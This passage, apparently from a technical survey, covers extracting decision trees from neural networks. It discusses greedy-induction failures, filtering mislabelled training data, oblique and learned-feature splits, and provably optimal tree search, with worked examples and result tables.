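The XOR problem in which a greedy program starts with the decoy $x_3$ shows how much this can help. A single polynomial neuron with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ computes the answer exactly. The training program accepts this neuron because each input alone is right only half the time, and no later neuron can improve on it. The finished network does not use $x_3$, so the projection deletes it, and there are no errors to clean.

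Find-node then has to choose between $x_1$ and $x_2$, neither of which is useful on its own. It splits on one, and splitting on the other completes the tree with four leaves instead of eight. A program that splits only when the gain is positive would stop at the root and be right half the time, which is worse than if the decoy had stayed.

The network succeeds here because each neuron takes two inputs together, while a greedy tree splits on one at a time. In effect, the selection step gives the tree a form of lookahead. With 20 inputs there are only 190 pairs to try, so this works even when many inputs are irrelevant, but only if some pair is already better than either of its inputs alone.

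### A case where it does not

Suppose now that all the inputs are relevant. There are three yes-no inputs, $a$, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and all eight combinations are equally common. The correct answer is $x_1$ if $a = 1$ and $x_2$ if $a = 0$, which is Sethi and Yoo's example with the inputs renamed. The polynomial $x_2 + a\,x_1 - a\,x_2$ computes it exactly, and two neurons are enough to classify every case correctly:

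$$n = 0.5 - 0.5\,a + a\,x_1, \qquad y = -0.25 + n + 0.5\,x_2$$

For example, if $a = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, then $n$ is 0.5 and $y$ is 0.75, so the network's answer is 1 whatever $x_1$ is. The 2004 version would accept both neurons, because it compares them by squared error. The mean squared error is 0.1875 for the best formula with $x_1$ alone, 0.125 for the first neuron and 0.0625 for the second.

This network uses all three inputs and makes no mistakes, so the method removes no inputs and no examples. Find-node receives the original problem. Testing $x_1$ or $x_2$ at the root makes two errors and testing $a$ makes four, so, like a program that uses information gain, it starts with $x_1$ or $x_2$ and needs five tests instead of these three:

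```
a = 1:
    x1 = 1: class 1
    x1 = 0: class 0
a = 0:
    x2 = 1: class 1
    x2 = 0: class 0
```

With a limit of two tests per path, this tree classifies every case correctly, while a tree that starts with $x_1$ or $x_2$ is right in 75 percent of cases. The greedy tree still gets stuck in a local optimum, even though the data have no noise or irrelevant inputs and a small axis-parallel tree separates the classes perfectly. The network's formula contains the information that would help, because $a$ appears in a product with another input, but the method passes on only the list of inputs.

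The 2005 version could do worse. If the "accuracy" it uses to compare a new neuron with its parents means the share of correct answers, the network never starts to grow, because $x_1$ alone is already right in 75 percent of cases and no formula with two of the three inputs does better. The final network would then use only $x_1$ or only $x_2$. Suppose it uses $x_1$. Cleaning removes the two cases in which $a = 0$ and $x_1$ differs from $x_2$. A single test on $x_1$ then separates the classes perfectly in the other six, but the removed cases were correctly labelled, so the tree is wrong on a quarter of all inputs.

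This problem also occurs with numerical inputs, not only yes-no ones. In *Statistical Preprocessing for Decision Tree Induction*, Murthy (1995) describes apparently simple datasets for which a small, accurate tree exists but no existing method found it. Murthy partly blames the measures used to rank splits. The proposed remedy is also a preprocessing step, which uses the labels to group the training examples into clusters, and it improved both axis-parallel and oblique trees.

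### Are the network's errors mostly noise?

The second claim is easier to test with data whose wrong labels are known. Brodley and Friedl created such data for *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* by deliberately corrupting labels between classes that people easily confuse. One of their problems is to recognise the type of land cover, such as tundra or grassland, from satellite measurements at 3,398 locations. They trained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier on three quarters of the training data and used them to judge the remaining quarter, repeating this until they had judged every example. Their "consensus" filter removes an example only if all three classifiers get it wrong. They then grew trees from the data with and without filtering:

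| Labels corrupted (%) | Accuracy, unfiltered (%) | Accuracy, filtered (%) | Leaves, unfiltered | Leaves, filtered | Removed examples with corrupted labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 188 | 121 | – |
| 3.5 | 83.1 | 85.8 | 271 | 129 | 35 |
| 6.8 | 80.8 | 85.2 | 322 | 145 | 47 |
| 14.2 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 402 | 195 | 57 |
| 29.4 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 468 | 268 | 58 |

Filtering clearly helps when many labels are wrong. But at the lowest level of corruption, only about a third of the removed examples had corrupted labels. The true share of wrong labels among them is somewhat higher, because the original data probably contained mistakes too.

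Schetinin and colleagues filter with a single classifier, which is less cautious than a consensus filter. At the 3.5 percent level, a single nearest-neighbour classifier discarded 18 percent of the uncorrupted examples, while the consensus filter discarded 6 percent. However, the consensus filter kept 14 percent of the corrupted examples, compared with 7 percent for the single classifier. Brodley and Friedl recommend the consensus filter when data are scarce, as they were for the first newborn, with 88 artifacts.

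The first row of the table matters for judging small trees. With no corrupted labels, filtering made the trees a third smaller and left their accuracy the same. John (1995), in *Robust Decision Trees*, obtained a similar result without a second classifier. John's program grows and prunes a C4.5 tree, removes every training example that the tree misclassifies, grows a new tree from the rest, and repeats this until the tree makes no errors on the remaining examples. The averages and four of the 21 datasets show the range of results:

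| | Accuracy, C4.5 (%) | Accuracy after removal (%) | Tree size, C4.5 | Tree size after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 21 datasets | 84.4 | 84.9 | 46.2 | 32.9 |
| Loan applications | 73.1 | 75.1 | 149.6 | 30.8 |
| Diabetes | 72.8 | 74.7 | 127.8 | 38.0 |
| Labour negotiations | 77.7 | 84.7 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 86.2 | 83.2 | 133.0 | 109.0 |

The loan tree shrank by 79 percent and the diabetes tree by 70 percent, although no network was involved. The EEG trees may therefore be small partly because difficult examples were removed, whichever classifier identified them. Having less data may also have made them smaller. Brodley and Friedl cite an analysis by Oates and Jensen that attributes about 42 percent of the reduction in John's trees to the smaller number of examples.

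The tic-tac-toe result in John's table shows that discarding examples can lower accuracy, which fell by three points. The labels follow from the rules of the game, so none are wrong. The program discarded correct examples of patterns that the first tree had failed to learn.

Recent studies with larger models also give mixed results. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses a trained model to flag suspicious examples in its training data, then retrains without them. Test accuracy rose in all 22 settings with noisy labels, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed it by less than two points either way, so the improvement came from which examples were removed. In 11 of the settings, the paper also compares ways of choosing the examples. On average, 93.7 percent of the examples its method flagged had wrong labels, and retraining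 without them gave an accuracy of 90.2 percent. When the examples with the highest loss were removed instead, a criterion closer to simple misclassification, 75.3 percent of them had wrong labels and accuracy was 85.8 percent.

*Step-E* (2025) gradually removes high-loss examples during training. On images with real human labelling errors, this raised accuracy by more than seven points over standard training and also worked better than filtering the data once. Schetinin and colleagues filter only once, after training.

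*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), a study of which apps Google removes from its store, found the opposite. The baseline model had an AUC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, of 0.793. Removing suspicious training examples never raised the AUC, and removing the apps with inconsistent predictions lowered it by 0.023. The study attributes this drop to the loss of difficult cases, which the model needs to place its boundary. The test labels probably contained the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels, so the measurements may also have hidden some real improvement.

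### When the removed errors are real cases

A network can misclassify a correctly labelled example for several reasons. The pattern may be so rare that learning it hardly lowers the training error. The network may be unable to represent it, as when the 2005 rule stops growth at $x_1$. Or the inputs may not contain enough information. If 30 percent of the segments with certain feature values are artifacts, even the best network will classify them all as normal, and cleaning will delete that 30 percent. The experts who labelled the EEGs could see heart and muscle signals that the network did not receive, so some of their labels that look like errors may be correct.

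In all three situations, the smaller class usually suffers most. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class might vanish from filtered data altogether. This almost happened in one of Brodley and Friedl's experiments, which used ten weather measurements to predict the severity of bush fires in Australia. Severity 1 means no fire, and 2 to 8 are fires of increasing severity. The filter in this case removed an example if at least two of the three classifiers got it wrong:

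| | Days without fire | Days with fire |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2,481 | 972 |
| After filtering | 2,096 | 49 |

The filter deleted 95 percent of the fire examples, and the new decision tree was strongly biased towards predicting no fire. Accuracy still rose from 62.0 to 70.6 percent because about 70 percent of days have no fire, but such a tree would be of little use to a fire service.

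The same could happen with EEG artifacts. In the 40-newborn experiment, the polynomial networks missed almost half of the artifacts in the test recordings. If they missed a similar share in the training recordings, cleaning removed nearly half of the artifacts that the tree was supposed to learn to detect. Networks usually make errors less often on training data than on test data, so the share was probably lower, but Schetinin and Schult do not report it. Counting the removed examples of each class would show whether this happened.

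### Removing examples or relabelling them

A program can also keep the misclassified examples and replace their labels with the network's answers. TREPAN and *NeC4.5* (Zhou and Jiang, 2004) both do this with their training data. NeC4.5 trains several networks, replaces every training label with their combined answer, adds generated examples labelled by the networks, and grows a C4.5 tree from the result. In Zhou and Jiang's experiments, these trees could predict new cases better than ordinary C4.5 trees. The generated examples may account for part of the improvement, since they also reduce the shortage of data deep in the tree.

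Relabelling suits someone who wants to describe the network, because the data then include the regions where the network is wrong. For someone who wants an accurate tree, the better choice depends on which one is correct when the network and the label disagree. Relabelling corrects a wrong label and keeps a useful example, but it does more damage than removal if the label was right. Suppose ten genuine artifacts with unusual values lie far from all the other examples, and the network classifies them as normal. Removal leaves that region empty, and the tree may still classify it correctly if a nearby threshold extends that far. Relabelling puts ten false "normal" examples there, and the tree may add a test to fit them. Zhou describes this conflict between fidelity and accuracy.

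There is little evidence that relabelling works better in practice. In the app-store study, switching the labels of the most suspicious apps helped no more than removing those apps. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) cautions that relabelling often leaves errors in place or adds new ones. Brodley and Friedl suggest relabelling an example when all the classifiers agree on the same other class, and discarding it when they agree only that the label is wrong, but they left this for future work.

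For small datasets, asking an expert is better than either. John mentions a proposal by Guyon, Boser and Vapnik to show suspicious examples to a person before discarding them. Schetinin and colleagues removed 30 ten-second segments, so an EEG expert would have had five minutes of recording to check.

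## Splitting on combinations of inputs and on learned features

Find-node works with fewer inputs than the network started with, but each of its tests still compares a single input with a threshold. Other methods split on weighted sums of the inputs or on the activations of a trained network's hidden units. This can make the tree much smaller, but makes each test harder to understand.

### One slanted test instead of a staircase

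Suppose two inputs take all values between 0 and 1 equally often, and the correct answer is class 1 whenever $x_1 > x_2$. The oblique test $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ classifies every case correctly. An axis-parallel tree has to follow the diagonal with a staircase, and every edge of the staircase needs its own test. A staircase with $s$ edges leaves $s+1$ triangles between itself and the diagonal. Their total area is smallest when they are all the same size, and the share of misclassified cases is then

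$$(s+1)\times\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s+1}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{2(s+1)}$$

One test misclassifies 25 percent of cases. Reducing the error to 1 percent takes 49 tests, and reducing it to 0.1 percent takes 499.

Oblique tests also remove some of the cases where greedy induction gets stuck. For the XOR of two yes-no inputs, splitting on either input alone gains nothing, but the test $x_1 + x_2 > 0.5$ separates one of the four equally common cases from the other three and gains 0.311 bits. Adding the test $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$ completes the tree.

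The best oblique split is hard to find. With $n$ examples and $d$ inputs, there are only $n \times d$ different axis-parallel splits, so a program can try them all. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, put the number of oblique splits at up to $2^d\binom{n}{d}$. For 2,000 examples with ten inputs, that is 20,000 axis-parallel splits and up to about $3 \times 10^{29}$ oblique ones. Heath proved in 1992 that finding the oblique split with the fewest misclassified examples is NP-hard. Even the search for a single test can therefore get stuck in a local optimum.

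### How OC1 searches for a test

Breiman and colleagues published the first method for growing oblique trees in 1984, as an option in CART. The method improves a test by adjusting one weight at a time. Murthy and colleagues kept this idea in their program OC1 and added random moves.

An oblique test has the form $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + a_{d+1} > 0$. Let $V_j$ be the value of the left side for example $j$. If only the weight $a_m$ may change, and all input values are positive, the example passes the test when the new weight exceeds

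$$U_j = \frac{a_m x_{jm} - V_j}{x_{jm}}$$

where $a_m$ is the old weight and $x_{jm}$ is the example's value for input $m$. The program calculates $U_j$ for every example, sorts the results, and picks the threshold that best separates the classes, much as C4.5 does with an ordinary numerical input.

The eight cleaned examples from the worked example for find-node show how well this can work. OC1 starts from the best axis-parallel split, $x_1 > 5$, in which $x_2$ has a weight of 0. When the program varies that weight, $U_j$ is $(5 - x_1)/x_2$. This is negative for F, G and H, 0.22 for E, 0.44 for A, and 1 for B, C and D. Any weight between 0.22 and 0.44 therefore separates the classes. With a weight of 1/3, the test is

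$$x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_2 > 5$$

and it classifies all eight examples correctly, which takes an axis-parallel tree at least two tests.

Often no change to a single weight improves the split, although changing several together would. OC1 then picks a random direction, calculates the best distance to move along it, and changes all the weights together. By default it makes up to five of these jumps each time it gets stuck. It also runs the whole search from 20 starting positions and keeps the best result. If the best axis-parallel split is better, OC1 uses that instead.

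### Discriminants and linear machines

Linear discriminant analysis avoids this search by calculating the weights directly. If $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the average inputs of the two classes and the matrix $S$ measures how widely the examples scatter around them, the weights are

$$w = S^{-1}(m_1 - m_0)$$

This direction separates the averages as far as possible relative to the scatter within the classes. For the same eight examples and a threshold halfway between the averages, the test is $x_1 + 0.51\,x_2 > 6.5$, which also classifies every example correctly. There are no local optima, but the formula doesn't minimise the number of errors, and a few extreme examples can tilt the boundary.

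A discriminant tree applies this calculation at each node. A projection-pursuit tree instead searches for the direction that maximises a chosen measure of separation, then places a threshold along it. The measure can be chosen to suit the data better, but the search can again stop at a local optimum.

A linear machine handles any number of classes. It has one weight vector per class and assigns an input $x$ to the class $j$ with the highest value of $w_j \cdot x$. During training, it looks at one example at a time. When it assigns an example of class $j$ to class $k$ by mistake, it makes the correction

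$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + c\,x, \qquad w_k \leftarrow w_k - c\,x$$

where $c$ sets the size of the step. If some linear machine can classify all the training examples correctly, this procedure finds one in a finite number of steps. Otherwise the weights never settle, and a correction for one example may spoil a machine that was right about most of the others. Gallant's pocket algorithm therefore keeps a copy of the best weights so far. In its "ratchet" version, it replaces the copy only when the new weights classify more of the training examples correctly.

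Murthy and colleagues compared OC1 with LMDT, which grows trees with a linear machine at each node. They used three artificial problems whose smallest trees they knew. In the first, a single flat boundary separates two classes in ten dimensions. In the others, four parallel slanted lines divide a plane into five bands, and a rotated checkerboard has eight classes. Each problem had 2,000 examples:

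| | Ten-input boundary | Parallel lines | Rotated checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible tree | 2 leaves | 5 leaves | 8 leaves |
| OC1 without random moves | 89.8%, 67.0 leaves | 98.3%, 21.6 leaves | 98.4%, 35.5 leaves |
| OC1 with random moves | 97.2%, 13.9 leaves | 99.6%, 5.5 leaves | 99.8%, 8.7 leaves |
| LMDT | 99.7%, 2.2 leaves | 89.6%, 41.9 leaves | 95.7%, 70.1 leaves |

The random moves shrank the trees by about three quarters or more. OC1 had trouble finding the single boundary in ten dimensions, a problem that suits a linear machine perfectly, but it found it consistently with ten restarts and 200 jumps. LMDT did much worse when one flat boundary was not enough.

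These random moves help OC1 find a better test at a node. However, OC1 still grows the tree greedily, so it can miss a test that scores worse at that node but would lead to a better tree.

### Smaller trees with longer tests

On real data, oblique splits had less effect on accuracy than on size. The fairest comparison is between OC1 and the same program limited to axis-parallel splits:

| | Faint stars and galaxies | Breast cancer | Boston housing | Diabetes |
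|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 95.0%, 13.0 leaves | 96.2%, 2.8 leaves | 82.4%, 6.9 leaves | 74.4%, 5.4 leaves |
| OC1, axis-parallel only | 94.0%, 29.3 leaves | 94.5%, 6.4 leaves | 81.8%, 8.6 leaves | 73.8%, 11.4 leaves |
| C4.5 | 93.3%, 77.9 leaves | 95.3%, 9.8 leaves | 83.2%, 28.2 leaves | 71.4%, 56.3 leaves |

Oblique splits raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 points and cut the number of leaves by more than half on three of these four datasets. The much larger gap between OC1 and C4.5 comes mostly from other differences between the programs, such as how they prune.

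Counting leaves also makes oblique trees look simpler than they are. In the astronomy problem, each object has 14 measurements. An oblique tree with 13 leaves has 12 tests, each with up to 14 weights and a threshold, for a total of up to 180 numbers. The axis-parallel tree has about 28 tests, each with one measurement and one threshold, for a total of about 57 items. Murthy and colleagues concede in a footnote that an oblique tree with fewer leaves may contain more information than an axis-parallel one.

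Selecting inputs before building an oblique tree can make its tests shorter. In separate experiments with data from the Hubble Space Telescope, Murthy and colleagues reduced 20 inputs to two before running OC1, and the trees became simpler and more accurate. The selection step that Schetinin and colleagues use before find-node could therefore also be used before building an oblique tree.

### 120 tests for 16 age groups

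Schetinin's *A Neural Network Decision Tree for Learning Concepts from EEG Data*, which predates the work on extracted trees, used oblique tests to estimate newborns' ages from their sleep EEGs. A mismatch between a baby's estimated and true age might indicate a problem with brain development. The data came from 65 healthy newborns aged 35 to 51 weeks, in 16 age groups, and contained 59,069 ten-second segments with 72 features each.

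Schetinin trained one linear test for each pair of the 16 age groups, or 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 tests, instead of separating all the groups at once. Each test assigns +1 to one group of its pair and −1 to the other. A group's total is the sum of the values it receives from the 15 tests that involve it, and the segment is assigned to the group with the highest total. With three groups and a segment from the second, for example, the totals would ideally be 0, 2 and −2.

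Least squares determines the weights of each test, which for two classes gives the same direction as linear discriminant analysis. The harder problem is choosing the inputs. To escape the local optima of greedy selection, Schetinin made the choice partly random:

1. Measure how accurate each input is by itself, and rank the inputs from best to worst.
2. Go down the list and try each input with a probability that depends on its accuracy.
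3. Keep an input that was tried only if it makes the test more accurate.
4. Repeat the pass 5 to 25 times and keep the best test.

Like OC1's restarts, the repeated passes give the program several chances to avoid a poor combination. According to the article, an input's probability of being tried is its accuracy divided by the sum of all 72 accuracies. The program can't have used this formula, because it would then have tried only one input per pass on average, while the finished tests use between 7 and 58 inputs. In the 2005 chapter, Schetinin and colleagues divide by the highest accuracy instead, which fits these numbers.

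The 120 tests together classified 80.1 percent of 19,670 test segments correctly. Always choosing the largest group would be right about 14 percent of the time. Schetinin and Schult report in *A Neural-Network Technique to Learn Concepts from Electroencephalograms* that a linear machine trained with the pocket algorithm reached no more than 71.6 percent. Combining the predictions for all the test segments from a recording by vote gave the correct result for 57 of the 65 recordings.

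However, the training and test segments came from the same 65 babies, and four of the age groups contained only one baby each. In those groups, a classifier that recognises the baby will appear to recognise the age. The artifact detectors lost much of their accuracy on other newborns, and this classifier might too. A proper test would need several babies in every age group, with some of them kept out of training.

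The model that Schetinin calls a decision tree has no path from a root to a leaf. It applies all 120 tests to every segment, and these tests contain between 840 and 6,960 weights in total. This avoids the problem of bad early splits, but the model also lacks the short sequence of tests that makes a tree readable.

### How a network separates the classes

A tree can also split on the activations of a network's hidden layers. If the classes become easier to separate from one layer to the next, a tree built on a late layer needs fewer splits than one built on the inputs.

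*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) cites experiments in which a measure of class overlap shrank by a roughly constant factor from one layer to the next. If each layer halved it, eight layers would reduce it to 1/256. The paper studies simplified networks without transfer functions and finds similar compression within each class. *CLUE* (2025) finds that language models' hidden activations from successful and failed attempts largely overlap in early layers but form distinct clusters in the last ones.

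The improvement isn't always steady. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) found that separation increased with every layer on simple images such as handwritten digits. On more complex images, the first layers left it unchanged or temporarily reduced it. A tree grown on an early layer may therefore have no advantage over one grown on the raw inputs.

Even well-separated clusters may require oblique splits, because the direction that separates two classes usually involves many hidden units and an axis-parallel test can use only one.

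### Trees that test whether units are on

Gopinath and colleagues grow ordinary trees on a layer of ReLU units, but each split depends only on whether a unit is on or off. A path through the tree gives a rule such as "if these units are on and those are off, the network predicts class 1". A program called Reluplex can try to prove that the rule holds for every input.

They applied this to a network with six hidden layers of 50 units each, which gives drones turning advice to prevent collisions. One path through a tree on the fifth layer predicted the advice "clear of conflict" and covered 109,417 of the 384,221 available inputs. They then used this path to split a safety proof into two easier parts, which reduced the running time from 31 minutes to 7.

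But the rule from the tree held only for the recorded inputs, not for every possible input. Gopinath and colleagues had to strengthen it before Reluplex could prove that it held for every input it covered. The final version fixed the state of 48 of the layer's 50 units, which made it too long to read as an explanation.

### Neural-backed decision trees

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces only the last layer of an image classifier with a tree. That layer has one weight vector per class. To build the tree, the method repeatedly pairs the classes or groups of classes whose vectors are most similar. Each class becomes a leaf, and each group becomes a node whose vector is the average of the vectors below it. At every node, the program compares the image's features with the vectors of the two branches and turns the results into a probability for each branch.

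The program multiplies the probabilities along every path and picks the leaf with the highest product. If it only followed the more likely branch at each split, one early mistake would decide the answer. Suppose the root gives the left branch 55 percent and the right branch 45 percent. If the best leaf on the left has a probability of 60 percent within its branch and the best one on the right has 95 percent, the products are 0.33 and 0.43. The program picks the leaf on the right, even though the left branch was more likely at the root.

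Finally, Wan and colleagues retrain the network with an extra term in the loss that rewards correct decisions in the tree. They tested the method with ResNet18, a standard image network, on datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes:

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.97 | 75.92 | 64.13 |
| Neural-backed tree | 94.82 | 77.09 | 64.23 |
| Neural-backed tree without the extra loss term | 94.38 | 61.93 | 45.51 |
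| Greedy tree on the network's features | 93.97 | 64.45 | 52.09 |
| OC1 tree on the network's features | 94.33 | 38.67 | 15.63 |

With ten classes, the features separate them so well that almost any tree works. With more classes, the neural-backed trees match or slightly beat the original network, while both kinds of greedily grown tree do much worse, which Wan and colleagues attribute to overfitting. But without the extra loss term, their own trees are less accurate than the greedy ones on the two larger problems. The good results therefore depend on retraining the network so that its features suit the tree, and the tree then describes the retrained network instead of the original.

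The accuracies alone don't determine the tree's fidelity to the original network. The tree and the network agree whenever both are right, which happens on at least 94.97 + 94.82 − 100 = 89.8 percent of the CIFAR10 test images. For CIFAR100, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 53.0 percent.

Wan and colleagues name the nodes automatically, using a dictionary of related nouns. A node with cats and dogs as the leaves below it, for example, is named "mammal". The name describes the classes below the node, which isn't necessarily what the node responds to. To check this, they showed the node labelled "animal or vehicle" images from 71 classes that it had not learned. It put 74.8 percent of them on the correct side, compared with 66.1 percent for the original network, so the name describes what the node responds to fairly well but not reliably.

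Wan and colleagues also tested the trees in a survey where each participant saw three images and had to identify the one the model had misclassified. They point out that almost three times as many answers were correct with the tree's decisions as a guide (237 of 600) as with heat maps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network (87 of 600). Guessing would get about 200 right, though, so the tree's explanations helped only a little, and the heat maps seem to have misled people.

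Another survey used very blurry images on which the tree and the original network disagreed. Participants sided with the tree in 52 percent of their answers and with the network in 28 percent, although each was right in exactly 30 percent of the cases. Participants evidently found the tree's explanations more convincing.

### Sparse oblique trees on deep features

*Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2021) leaves the network unchanged and grows a tree to imitate its last few layers. The tree is trained with tree alternating optimisation, which repeatedly adjusts the tests throughout a tree instead of fixing each one as the tree grows. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to exactly zero, so each test uses only some of the features.

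Their main experiment used VGG16, a deep image network, on 16 classes such as goldfish, lion and fire engine. The tree received the activations of the 8,192 units in the last convolutional layer, which is the last layer that scans the image for local patterns. A stronger penalty gives a smaller tree:

| | Tests | Leaves | Features used | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | – | – | 8,192 | 6.79 |
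| Weak penalty | 25 | 26 | 4,423 | 7.62 |
| Medium penalty | 19 | 20 | 1,366 | 7.90 |
| Strong penalty | 15 | 16 | 408 | 9.56 |

The medium tree's error rate is only 1.1 percentage points higher than the network's, and the tree uses a sixth of the network's features. Their error rates imply that the two agree on at least 85.3 percent of the test images. They agree on at least 99.8 percent of the training images, because the tree made no errors there and the network made almost none.

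Hada and colleagues also checked whether the tree had identified features that the network relies on. The activations are never negative, and the thresholds in their trees are almost zero, so switching off all the features with positive weights in a test sends every image down the same branch. They could force the tree to give any class they chose by doing this at each node along a path. When they switched off the same features in VGG16, the network's output usually changed as the tree predicted. This is better evidence than agreement on ordinary images, because a tree could agree with the network while relying on different features.

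### Where the difficulty goes

More powerful features can always make a tree smaller. In the extreme case, the feature is the network's own output, and the single test "output exceeds 0.5" reproduces a two-class network with 100 percent fidelity but doesn't explain how the network reaches its decisions. Gopinath and colleagues similarly note that a rule from a layer close to the output may cover everything that leads to a given answer without adding anything new.

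The size of a tree is therefore a fair measure of comprehensibility only if the reader understands its features. The 15-test tree for VGG16 replaces the layers that turn 8,192 features into a class. It doesn't explain how the earlier layers turn an image into those features, and most of the processing needed to recognise a lion happens in those earlier layers. The problem is milder for weighted sums of known inputs, because every term has a meaning, but a doctor still can't easily judge whether a weighted sum of 30 EEG features makes medical sense.

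Supporters of these methods can reply that people can check features one at a time. If a tree uses 408 features, someone can look at the images that most strongly activate each one, name it, and switch it off to see whether the network's answers change as expected. At five minutes per feature, this would take 34 hours, which is a lot of work but possible for an important system, whereas checking every combination of activations in the network would be impossible.

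Splitting on learned features works only if each feature has one meaning. A hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things, and the images that activate it most strongly may show only one of them. One remedy is to train a layer to output concepts that people have named in advance, such as "has wings", and grow the tree on those. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each has a single meaning. In both cases, someone still has to test whether each name matches what the feature responds to. A feature called "has wings" may respond to blue sky, and a tree that splits on it can then look sensible on photos of birds in flight but fail on a bird on the ground.

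The one-test EEG tree from 2005 shows that a combined feature can work well when its meaning is clear. The tree applies a threshold to the summed subdelta power of two electrodes, which is equivalent to an oblique split with equal weights. An EEG expert can understand this test without studying the network.

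## Searching for the best tree as a whole

More powerful tests can make a tree smaller, but a greedy program can still choose the wrong test first. The direct remedy is to compare whole trees. Programs can now do this for small trees and prove that no better tree exists than the one they find.

### Scoring a whole tree

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, score a tree by its error plus a penalty for each leaf. To describe a network $f_N$, one counts disagreements with the network as errors:

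$$R(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[T(x_i) \neq f_N(x_i)] + \lambda\,H(T)$$

The first term is the share of the $N$ examples on which the tree and the network disagree, and $H(T)$ is the number of leaves. $\lambda$ determines how much an extra leaf must increase agreement to be worth adding. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the leaf must make the tree agree with the network on at least another 1 percent of the examples.

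For the XOR problem with the decoy $x_3$, a single leaf scores $0.5 + \lambda$, a test on the decoy scores $0.25 + 2\lambda$, and the correct four-leaf tree scores $4\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, these are 0.51, 0.27 and 0.04, so a search over whole trees picks the correct tree even though its first test looks useless. If the penalty $\lambda$ is between 0.125 and 0.25, even a perfect search picks the test on the decoy, and above 0.25 it picks a single leaf.

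### Proving that no better tree exists

A full tree of depth 3 has seven tests. With 100 yes-no features, there are $100^7$, or $10^{14}$, ways to fill them. Dynamic programming avoids most of this work. Once the root test is fixed, the best left branch doesn't depend on the right one, so a program can solve the two separately. If $L(D,d)$ is the lowest possible cost for a set of examples $D$ with at most $d$ further levels of tests, then

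$$L(D,d) = \min\Big(leaf(D),\; \min_t\,\big[L(D_t,\,d-1) + L(D_{\bar t},\,d-1)\big]\Big)$$

where $leaf(D)$ is the cost of stopping with one leaf, and test $t$ divides $D$ into $D_t$ and $D_{\bar t}$. The program also stores each result, because testing $x_1$ and then $x_2$ produces the same groups as testing them in the opposite order. Two tests on 100 features can define at most 19,800 different groups. Trying every third test on each of them takes about two million evaluations instead of $10^{14}$.

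Branch and bound reduces the work further by discarding trees that cannot beat the best one found so far. Suppose the best tree so far has five leaves and disagrees with the network on 4 percent of examples. At $\lambda = 0.01$ its score is 0.09. Any tree with nine or more leaves scores at least 0.09 even if it agrees with the network on every example, so the program can ignore all such trees.

Another bound rules out numerical thresholds close to one already tested. Suppose a node has 1,000 examples sorted by one feature, and the best solution so far makes 20 errors there. The program finds that splitting after the 400th example leads to at least 50 errors, however well it chooses the tests below. Moving the threshold by 30 places sends only 30 examples to the other branch. If the new split allowed fewer than 20 errors, moving the threshold back while keeping the two branches as they are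 would add at most 30 errors, for a total under 50. That contradicts the 50-error minimum, so no threshold from the 370th to the 430th example can improve on 20 errors.

The search ends when the best score found equals the lower bound, which is the lowest score still possible. If someone stops it earlier, no other tree can beat the best score by more than the difference between the two. With a best score of 0.09 and a lower bound of 0.08, for example, the possible improvement is at most 0.01. Schetinin and colleagues complained that extraction came without a guarantee against local solutions. This search provides one, but only for the given examples, the permitted tests and the chosen size limit.

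### From yes-no features to raw measurements

Breiman and colleagues considered optimal trees when they developed CART, but the computers of the time could not find them. General-purpose optimisation software later solved small cases. Progress then became much faster with specialised programs, starting with DL8 in 2007 and its successor DL8.5 in 2020. Lin and colleagues' program GOSDT detects more repeated subproblems than DL8.5 because it identifies each subproblem by the examples it contains rather than by the tests that led to it.

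*MurTree* (Demirović, Lukina and colleagues, 2020) added a fast routine for the last two levels of a tree. The routine counts how often each pair of features occurs together in each class and calculates the errors of all depth-2 trees from these counts. On a credit dataset with 1,000 applicants and 112 yes-no features, MurTree found the best depth-4 tree in two seconds, while DL8.5 took 326. At depth 5, MurTree took 86 seconds, and DL8.5 did not finish within ten minutes.

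The number of features affects the running time more than the number of examples does. In another experiment, MurTree found the best tree of each size up to 31 tests, with a maximum depth of 5. This took 150 seconds for 30,000 credit records with 44 features, but 850 seconds for 155 hepatitis patients with 361 features. Numerical data therefore slow these programs down, because every threshold needs a separate yes-no feature. Considering only some thresholds saves time but can exclude the best tree. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which a common shortcut of this kind lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 percent.

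Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025), in *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, present ConTree, which searches the numerical thresholds directly and uses the bound on neighbouring thresholds. They compared it with Quant-BnB, an earlier program for numerical data, and stopped each run after four hours. The table gives running times in seconds for five of their 16 datasets:

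| | Examples | Features | Quant-BnB, depth 3 | ConTree, depth 3 | ConTree, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 1,097 | 4 | 2 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Faults in steel plates | 1,552 | 27 | over 14,400 | 55 | 12,331 |
| Eyes open or closed, from EEG | 11,984 | 14 | 8,535 | 136 | over 14,400 |
| Pulsar candidates | 14,318 | 8 | 13,147 | 74 | over 14,400 |
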